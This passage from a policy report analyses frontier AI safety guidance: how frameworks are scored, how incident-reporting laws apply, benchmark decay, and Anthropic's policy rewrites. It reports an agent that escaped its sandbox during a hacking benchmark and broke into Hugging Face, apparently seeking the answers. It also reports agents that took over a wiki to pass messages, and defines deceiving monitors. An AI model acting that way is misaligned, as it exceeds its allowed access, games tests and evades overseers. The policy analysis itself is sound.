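The scorers agree less about the middle of the ranking. SaferAI put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the Index put Google DeepMind well ahead overall. AI Lab Watch, another scoring project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments, whereas the other scorers also count safety research, for example. Small scoring choices also affect the order. On SaferAI's rounded figures, the two companies tie in the first three areas, so Meta's lead comes entirely from governance, where it scored 15% and Google DeepMind scored 12%.

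Absolute scores are harder to compare. Anthropic's framework earned 34% from one group and B- from another, though the Index assessed a later version. A single score mostly reflects the scorer's choice of criteria, so it doesn't prove that a company is careful or careless.

Studies rarely publish how often their scorers agreed with each other. Wang and colleagues, the exception, report that their two scorers initially gave the same answer on 363 of 480 judgements (75.6%). Two people awarding points at random at the study's average rate would agree about half the time, so the scorers were roughly midway between chance and full agreement. They often disagreed because the promises were vague. For instance, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. The researchers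 settled such cases by discussion.

The similar rankings may also reflect a shared bias. All these scorers rely heavily on what companies publish, so a large company with staff to write long policies has an advantage with each of them. The Index and SaferAI also divide frameworks into the same four areas, which makes their agreement on frameworks less independent. Scorers can notice when a promised document never appears, as with Grok 4, but finding out that a developer ran a promised test badly would require access to its internal records, which an auditor might have.

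Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the Index's survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the Index does not suit the way it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify many of its models, so its objection is fair for any indicator that assumes the developer still controls a model after release. The objection does not explain why Mistral still had not published a safety framework.

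## Who decides what guidance means when texts disagree?

Researchers who score whether companies keep their promises must first decide what each promise means. Developers must likewise interpret their legal duties, often within a few days. Texts with similar wording can give different answers about the same event, and only some have an authority that can resolve the difference.

### One break-in, three texts

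The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test case. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI agents find and exploit software flaws. An agent escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's investigators believe it was looking for the benchmark's solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They recovered about 17,600 of its actions from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agent reached was five datasets that appeared to be linked to hacking benchmarks. No injuries have been reported.

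Companies that signed the EU code must report a "serious incident" to the AI Office. In the code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the deadline depends on the harm. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, after it becomes aware that its model was involved. Under that wording, the break-in looks reportable.

The code's glossary makes this less certain, because it gives priority to the AI Act's definitions. The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not include break-ins, so a company could argue that access to five datasets did no serious harm and need not be reported. The AI Office could reply that signatories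 promised to report cyberattacks. *EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the code leaves unanswered.

Lawyers can also dispute whether the Act covers a test. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the break-in outside the Act's reporting rules. But the European Commission's *Recital 115* page refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", and signatories of the code promised to report incidents throughout a model's life. The exemption also may not fit the facts, since CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes a test of two models, only one of which was unreleased.

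California's SB 53 uses a different term, "critical safety incident". The statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, covers four situations:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
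- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

Theft of weights and loss of control do not count without an injury, and the harm was far below the statute's catastrophic scale, so only deception remains. The agent got around OpenAI's controls, but lawyers could disagree about whether escaping from a sandbox deceives anyone. The exception for tests would probably not help OpenAI, because ExploitGym is meant to bring out hacking, not deception of the developer. The company would still have to judge whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

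LawAI, a legal research institute, says it is "far from clear" whether the break-in was reportable under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that state laws do not cover what happened.

If the event is reportable in California, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act covers the same four categories but allows only 72 hours. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), that period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to the July break-in. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury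 has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The table shows how the three texts apply to the July break-in and to three invented variations on it, assuming that the EU Act covers the test and that New York's law is in force.

| What the agent does | EU code: AI Office | SB 53: Office of Emergency Services | RAISE Act: Department of Financial Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks into a company and reads five datasets | Five days, if the breach counts as serious | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable |
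| Copies its own weights to an outside server; nobody is hurt | Five days | Not reportable, unless it deceived the developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | Same test as California |
| Disables a hospital's network, and a patient dies | Ten days for the death; two if the disruption is serious and irreversible | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deceives the developer's monitoring but harms nobody | Probably a near miss, with no separate report due | 15 days, if it shows greater catastrophic risk | 72 hours, on the same condition |

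The texts differ on which incidents are reportable. Copying the weights is reportable in the EU but probably not in the two states. An agent that hides from its developer may be reportable in the states but not in the EU, because the EU's code calls for data on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident.

Suppose the developer learns of the hospital case at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027. New York's deadline is 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, the EU deadline for the death is 11 March, and California's is 16 March. All three deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so a company with poor monitoring may get more time. OpenAI said it became aware of the July break-in only after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox, who reports and who answers* (2026). New York's "reasonable belief" wording at least stops a company from waiting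 until it is certain.

Other laws may require a report from the victim. The law firm HSF Kramer advises that a personal data breach can be reportable under British and EU data protection law even when no human carried out the attack. If the agent had reached personal data, Hugging Face might have had to notify a data protection authority while OpenAI had nothing to report under SB 53. Congress has passed no law on reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The federal practices of October 2026 would treat the break-in as an "SI control incident", but they are voluntary.

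### What counts as an independent evaluation?

The EU code gives the strictest definition of an independent evaluator. The evaluator must not depend on the company financially, operationally or in its management, and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. SB 53 defines 12 terms, but not "independent" or "third party". It only requires large developers to describe how they work with third parties, as METR's *Frontier AI regulations* notes.

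New York's bill would originally have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law requires large developers to explain how they use third parties and to report how much outside evaluators were involved in testing a new model. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as the first in the country to require third-party safety auditors. An audit may not include testing the model, so the Illinois and EU requirements may call for different work.

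Suppose a firm earns 80% of its income from one developer and tests that developer's model for a fixed fee. Under SB 53, the developer could describe the firm as a third party. The firm might also satisfy AEF-1, the evaluators' own conditions, if its fee does not depend on its findings and the developer cannot suppress them. It would probably fail the EU definition because it depends financially on the developer. If the developer wrote "independently evaluated" in its system card, the claim could be reasonable under one text and misleading under another.

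### Who can settle a reading in the EU?

The AI Office is the first to decide whether a provider of a general-purpose model has met its duties, but the Commission has published little on what makes an incident serious for these providers. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents, issued in September 2025, covers high-risk systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models. The Commission published a separate reporting template for those models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). The template follows the code's list of required information, so it helps a company that has already decided to report.

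The Court of Justice has the final say on what EU law means. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), it held that this authority covers harmonised standards. A builder had sued a supplier over crushed stone containing pyrite, a mineral that swelled and cracked the floors of a Dublin youth centre. The dispute depended partly on a European standard for such stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret it.

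The Court held that it could interpret the standard because the standard was part of EU law. The Commission had requested it, supervised the process and published a reference to it in the Official Journal, and following it had legal effects. There was a good argument against this view, since a private body had written the standard and nobody had to follow it. The Court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish court on how to prove a breach of the builder's contract.

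The second ruling concerned who may read the standards. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's lower court, the General Court, agreed. In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because harmonised standards are part of EU law and people need to be able to find out what the law requires.

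Both rulings should apply to EN 18286, the quality management standard that the Commission cited in October 2026, so the Court can interpret it and people can ask the Commission for a copy. The status of the code of practice is less clear. The AI Office appointed the code's chairs and the Commission found it adequate, which resembles the official involvement in *James Elliott*. But the code brings no presumption of conformity, which weakens the comparison. The Court does not appear to have ruled on the status of such a code.

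A ruling would probably come after the Commission fined a provider. The provider would challenge the fine in the General Court, and the loser could appeal to the Court of Justice. This would take years. The *James Elliott* ruling came more than a decade after the building work. A company that has five days to report a cyberattack has to act on its own reading of the law, perhaps after a phone call to the AI Office.

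### Who can settle a reading in the US?

State courts have the final say on what state statutes mean, but they may get few chances to interpret these ones. In California, only the attorney general can bring a case for penalties under SB 53. In New York, the attorney general enforces the RAISE Act and private parties cannot sue under it, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. A company in Hugging Face's position therefore could not sue under the New York law to get a ruling on what "critical safety incident" means.

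California and New York differ more in what their agencies can do. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no general power to write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts this with New York, where the Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the law "as needed". The department might, for example, explain when an escape from a sandbox counts as deception. California developers might well follow that interpretation, since the definitions are the same, but a California court would not have to.

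Keeping incident reports confidential slows the development of a shared interpretation of the rules. California and New York both exempt these reports from their public records laws. California will publish an anonymised summary each year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report, and it protects sensitive security details, but it also prevents developers from looking up how officials treated similar events. Publishing short, anonymised rulings on which incidents were reportable would solve much of this problem without exposing those details.

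Federal agencies cannot give a binding interpretation of a state statute, but they might try to have it struck down, because a presidential order directs them to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. A federal court hearing such a challenge would decide whether the state law could stand, and might not decide what its definitions mean.

Voluntary texts, including the Seoul commitments and the Dumfries House Principles, have no final interpreter. NIST can explain what it meant by "SI control incident", but a developer that disagrees can keep its own reading. A judge might consider the text in a negligence or contract case, but only to decide whether the company took reasonable care or kept its contract. This matters little while everyone roughly agrees on what a text requires, but it becomes a problem when a company claims to have followed the text and a critic says it has not.

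### The NSA sets the threshold and applies it

Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have cyber abilities that deserve special treatment, after consulting other officials. The order gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

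The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework for the review, which can last up to 30 days. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies, and the two sides together choose the "trusted partners" that get early access after the government does. The order cannot be read as creating a compulsory licence, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. So a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model could not rely on the order to sue.

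On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was final, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Axios reported in September that the final version had no process for public incident reporting, although the Hugging Face break-in had prompted calls for one. A White House official told Axios that work with industry to implement the framework was continuing.

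The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. With no outside expert checking the work, NSA testers who used weak prompts, for instance, could wrongly clear a dangerous model without the public or a rival evaluator knowing. The paper also objects to the lack of published criteria for trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the process against companies it is in conflict with. He gave the example of Anthropic, which was then in a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

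The arrangement has a reasonable defence. Publishing the tasks could help attackers and might let developers' models learn the answers in training, which would ruin the test. The NSA also knows more about offensive hacking than almost any outside evaluator. Companies can decline to take part, and the White House said it was not overseeing all new models, which it thought would chill speech and innovation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, and Londoño himself called it a step in the right direction.

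These arguments justify classifying the tasks, and perhaps the threshold, but not the rest of the framework. The government could publish how a developer applies, what conditions protect its model and how it can contest a result without revealing any hacking tasks. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. The extra step would take time, though, and the government has only 30 days with a model.

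### CAISSI's reporting line and its silence

CAISSI would be the obvious civilian body to explain what federal testing guidance means. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) raised doubts about its independence. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why safety reports on certain AI systems had stopped appearing.

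The centre also has no permanent director and little money. In April its director was hired and fired within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The centre's allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, which he thinks pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights non-profit, asks what role government testing has left if companies are also encouraged to set up their own evaluations or hire outsiders.

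Others told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. This is a serious argument for such a small organisation, because its findings may change nothing if they never reach the White House. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI. It pointed to its new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that the president has commissioned from his science advisers.

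The account of informal reporting to the White House comes from former officials, and nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. The halt in publication is easier to check and probably matters more to people outside government. NIST still published its guidance on agent incidents in October, but developers have no new examples of how federal testers apply their own methods to a real model. A reporting line to the White House would be less worrying if the centre published its results on a fixed schedule, because outsiders could then notice a missing or weakened report.

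### Who interprets in practice

A company's own lawyers usually interpret a text first. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to set up procedures for distinguishing a technical bug from a "critical safety incident" in time to meet New York's 72-hour deadline. The advice is practical, but it means staff decide whether the law covers an event before any official hears of it. If they call it a bug, the state may have no report to review. Members of the public can also report incidents, but only if they know about them.

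External evaluators interpret the vaguer terms, such as "adequate access" and "state of the art". When METR writes a template framework, or SecureBio says in a report that its access was too limited, it gives others a working definition of such terms. These interpretations are influential because few people outside the companies have tested frontier models. But the Associated Press points out that companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them, so an evaluator whose interpretation a company dislikes may not get to apply it in later tests.

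The first regulator to go to court can also influence how guidance is interpreted. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither CBS News nor IBTimes UK mentions a claim under SB 53. A judge in San Francisco may therefore address how securely a developer must run its tests before any court has interpreted SB 53's term "critical safety incident". OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

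OpenAI has filed an EU incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over and used to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived. The incident happened in the spring, so the date would help show how OpenAI and the Commission interpret the requirement to report "without undue delay". Regnier also said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. Other providers have learned a little more about what the Commission expects, but only from a press comment.

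### Do developers follow the strictest text?

A developer could avoid many of these disputes by following the strictest rule on each point. For incidents, it could write one report with the seven items the EU code first requires, including the chain of events and the company's response, and send it to every authority within New York's 72 hours, or sooner where the harm calls for a shorter deadline. California's form needs only four items, so the extra work would be small.

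There are some signs of this approach. OpenAI wrote a single governance framework for SB 53 and the EU code, and the wiki filing shows that it will report an event that did not obviously cause one of the harms listed in the Act. Filing also carries less legal risk than it might seem. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal.

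Other evidence suggests that companies favour the text that is easiest to follow. xAI signed only one chapter of the EU code, and Meta signed none of it. Anthropic separated the framework that California can enforce from its voluntary policy. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested these figures, and the larger one does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. The gap could reflect concealment or different views about which events the public needs to know about.

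Developers most likely adopt the strictest rule where it is easy to follow, such as a deadline or a form, and the most convenient one where a stricter rule could delay a release or create evidence for a lawsuit. There is too little public evidence to prove this, because companies rarely explain why they decided not to report something. But the incentive is clear in the July case. Under SB 53, a developer that reported the break-in as deception would be telling the state that its model had shown a materially increased risk of catastrophe. It could avoid this by reading "deceptive" narrowly.

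## How is guidance kept up to date?

Lawyers can interpret a word such as "deceptive" to cover events that its drafters did not foresee, but an outdated test or number eventually needs replacing. Most bodies that write guidance take years to revise it, while developers replace their leading models within months.

| Text, model or test | Time |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standard | Up to 36 months to write, then a review at least every five years |
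| EU code of practice | Nine months to write, then an update at least every two years |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Second draft almost two years old in December 2026, apparently with no final version |
| NIST AI 800-2 | First draft 11 months old in December 2026 |
| Leading models of July 2025 | Newer ones from the same three developers within seven months |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 18 months from publication until OpenAI dropped it |

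The models in the table come from a July 2025 statement by the chairs who drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. By February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. At that pace, Anthropic would release about seven top models between the code's publication and its first scheduled update. ISO does not have to review ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time until the end of 2028.

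### Tests that wear out

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and removed the faulty ones. Developers soon began routinely reporting scores on it when they released models.

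OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers had re-examined each of the 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the problem description did not mention.

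The problems had also leaked into training data. OpenAI used one model to question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about them, and each could reproduce the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the task for some problems.

Suppose a developer had promised in 2024 to add safeguards once a model solved 85% of SWE-bench Verified. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the set, so a model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score 83.6% and not trigger the promise. A model that had memorized the answers could trigger it without being better at programming. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 percentage points. The developer could keep its promise and still learn little about the danger.

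Replacing the test does not solve this, because the old threshold means something different on the new test. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate was initially 23.3%, at about the time leading models were scoring 75% on the old test. If a 50% threshold had been carried over unchanged, the same models would have gone from well above it to well below it. The new test aged quickly too. OpenAI reports that the pass rate on the test's 731 public problems rose to 80.3% in eight months, and has since audited the test for faults as well.

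A test can also become too easy to measure the best models. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its running record of these estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It estimated 16 hours or more for the model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a safety framework set its limit at 40 hours, this result would not show whether the model had reached it. The developer would have to build harder tasks, which takes time, or rely on judgement.

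Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, included placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act on its own. Staff later used better tasks without amending the policy, and Anthropic listed this among the cases where it may not have followed the policy's exact wording. In October 2024 it stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required an argument that each model was far enough below the danger thresholds. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

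By February 2026 the argument was also becoming hard to make. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of one threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, but admitted that ruling out this ability required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

### Ways to update a text

Laws and guidance often refer to other documents, and the form of the reference determines what happens when the other document changes. A dated reference, such as "ISO/IEC 42001:2023", means that edition even after ISO revises the standard. An undated reference, such as "ISO/IEC 42001", means the latest edition. With a dated reference, a company knows exactly what it has to do, but may be tied to an obsolete method. An undated reference stays current, but the body that owns the cited document can then change the company's duties without the legislature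 considering the change. US federal agencies may incorporate only a specific edition of an outside document into their regulations, so a regulation can fall out of date until the agency amends it to adopt the next edition.

The EU code often doesn't cite a specific text. Its signatories instead accept that they will often need to use at least the "state of the art", which changes as the field does. This wording doesn't need amending when methods change, but a company that runs a test in March cannot be sure which methods the AI Office will expect when it examines the test in September. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, describes this as a dilemma for standards writers, who can either revise specific requirements as fast as the technology changes or stay abstract and give users and auditors little guidance.

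A common compromise is to keep lasting principles in the main text and put the details in an annex that is easier to change. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) favours frameworks with built-in ways to incorporate new standards, and gives INSPIRE, the EU's scheme for sharing geographic data, as an example of harmful rigidity. The drawback of annexes is that the most important decisions may end up in the part that gets the least scrutiny.

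Legislators can also delegate the power to update rules. Under the AI Act, the Commission can amend the threshold of 10²⁵ operations and the annex of criteria for designating models with systemic risk. Its amendments take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object in time. This is faster than passing a new law, but it lets officials decide which companies the duties apply to.

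The chairs urged the Commission to use this power. They had drafted the safety chapter assuming it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Raising an outdated threshold would keep it from covering too many models, but it could still miss smaller models whose developers got more ability out of less computation.

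Scheduled reviews are slower but easier to plan for. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the AI Office is expected to coordinate updates to the code at least every two years, and new technology, new risks or experience of enforcement may prompt changes. The chairs had attached recommendations on reviewing the code to its third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025. In July they asked for a published procedure that would also allow emergency updates to take effect immediately in very rare cases. An emergency update could fix a dangerous fault without waiting for the review, but signatories would have to follow wording added after they signed.

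Between reviews, the AI Office can explain the code without changing it. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) describes a July 2026 meeting at which the AI Office told signatories that analysing how people use a model can form part of monitoring after release. The Office also said that companies may rely on the code's marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

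In October the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which covers a different part of the code, the commitment on who manages risk inside a company. It interprets that commitment from its wording, context and purpose, and adds a detailed checklist. Clarifications like these are quick and help companies that want to comply. But a company that reads only the code will no longer know everything the AI Office expects. Only officials and signatories attended the July meeting, so evaluators and campaign groups had to wait 17 days for the AI Office's report.

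Version numbers help readers follow such changes. The code requires a signatory that updates its framework to number and date the new version and explain how and why it changed. California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Neither rule gives outsiders a say before a change is made. Anthropic's voluntary policy went through four versions between 24 February and 26 May 2026. The company's board approves each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of its directors. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

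An expiry date forces the body that issued a document to decide whether to keep it. ISO reviews a technical specification such as TS 42119-2 after three years, and its rules recommend a maximum life of six. If NIST's drafts expired after a year, the agency would have had to renew, finish or withdraw the second draft of AI 800-1 in January 2026. Instead, developers have had to guess at the draft's status. But a useful text may lapse because its authors are too busy to renew it, or because opponents only have to wait for it to expire, so expiry dates suit drafts better than duties that protect the public.

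### When an update removes a rule

Governments and companies can use the same freedom to weaken guidance. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI and instructed agencies to write guidance. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework remained after the revocation, but there were no enforceable federal rules on developing or deploying openly released models.

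A president can revoke an executive order without consulting Congress or the public. When Biden's order was revoked, its reporting requirements lost their basis at once. The guidance that agencies had written under it remained but lost political support, and AI 800-1 stayed a draft. The Risk Management Framework was in a stronger position because Congress had asked for it and NIST had finished it nine months before Biden signed the order. AI 800-1 also cited an act of Congress but still stalled, so it seems to matter whether a text is finished when the government changes.

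Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite was more open, since the company announced it and gave reasons. The earlier policy implied that Anthropic would pause whenever it could not keep the risk acceptable, but it had always included an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. According to GovAI, the second version widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

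In the rewritten policy, the pledge to delay applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Even for these models, the pledge depends on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
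| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good |
| One competitor has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | A significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A careless competitor is close behind | No specific promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other three, and it may be the most likely situation in a race between several companies. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but that freedom is much weaker than a promise to pause.

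Anthropic mainly argues that one company cannot make the industry safe by stopping, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic author of the rewrite argues that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if others made no similar commitments. The author concedes that readers could easily think the promises were binding.

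These are reasonable arguments, but people noticed the promise to pause, not the warnings in the small print. The timing was also awkward, because Anthropic replaced the entry-level researcher threshold with the higher two-years-in-one threshold two weeks after admitting how hard it was to rule out that a model had crossed the old one. If a model crossed the old threshold, Anthropic had to show how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. The new policy does not include that requirement, though Anthropic's regular risk reports may cover some of the same material.

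The rewrite also added a requirement for Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally. Anthropic kept its yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures. In April it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. GovAI's first reaction to the rewrite was rather negative, but it became more positive on a closer look, partly because of the risk reports. GovAI also notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

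The record of changes could be more helpful. Anthropic's website has marked-up comparisons for the small revisions but none for the rewrite, and GovAI found no explanation for the removal of nuclear and radiological risks. A list of dropped promises with a reason for each would be easier to read than a marked-up version of a complete rewrite.

### Principles or detailed rules?

Anthropic's experience supports those who prefer principles to detailed rules. Its first policy required testing every three months, gave a figure of 1% of computing for elicitation and called for a sixfold safety buffer between tests and danger. Anthropic found that the testing interval led staff to run frequent tests instead of better ones, and that nobody could yet predict risk well enough to justify the size of the buffer. It once broke the rule by finishing a round of tests three days late to improve the elicitation,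 and got a better result. By 2026 it considered fixed lists of safeguards for future models "overly rigid" and asked for strong arguments instead.

The objection to principles is that they leave developers to interpret their own duties. Anthropic could admit to being three days late because the rule contained a number, but there is no such measure of a "strong argument". The company accepts that developers' ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly, and its policy leaves judgement calls about interpretation to its own Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are good enough. For now, its policy requires a full external review only if a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information, and people within Anthropic's own governance decide whether both conditions apply.

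Principles also need revision. Five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic had to clarify that its new threshold meant doubling the rate of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. Doubling the rate of progress is probably harder. A developer that wanted to avoid its duties could have left the wording vague.

Guidance could resolve much of the disagreement by treating procedures and tests differently. Detailed procedures can last for years. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites the TOP Guidelines on openness in research, which a committee proposed in 2015 and substantially updated only in 2025, after thousands of journals and organisations had adopted them. Rules on reporting an incident within 15 days, or on fixing a threshold before testing begins, should last just as long, so there is little reason to make them vague.

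Guidance on testing needs a principle in its main text, a dated annex that names the current test, and a rule for changing that test. When statisticians update the basket of goods behind a price index, they calculate the index with both the old and new baskets for an overlapping period so they can link the two. Developers could do the same by running the old and new tests on the same models and publishing the scores before they move a threshold. This would have shown immediately that 50% on SWE-bench Verified and 50% on SWE-Bench Pro were very different limits.

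## What happens when a developer ignores guidance?

Even up-to-date guidance achieves little if a developer can ignore it without consequences. Suppose a company releases a frontier model in February 2027 without testing whether the model can carry out cyberattacks. The company has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion and has signed both the EU code and the White House accord. It has promised in its safety framework to run a cyberattack test before every major release, and it claims in the system card that the model went through rigorous cyber testing.

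| Text | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, with the EU code | European Commission | Demand records, test the model, restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to €1.2 billion (3% of turnover) |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | Seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | Seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
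| Illinois's SB 315 | Outside auditors, from 2028 | Record the missing test, if the audit covers it |
| The company's system card | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Order the company to stop misleading people, and seek fines if it breaks the order |
| White House accord | Nobody | Nothing formal |
| NIST's drafts, the International Network's advice, the Dumfries House Principles | Nobody directly | A court might treat them as evidence of reasonable care |

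### The European Commission

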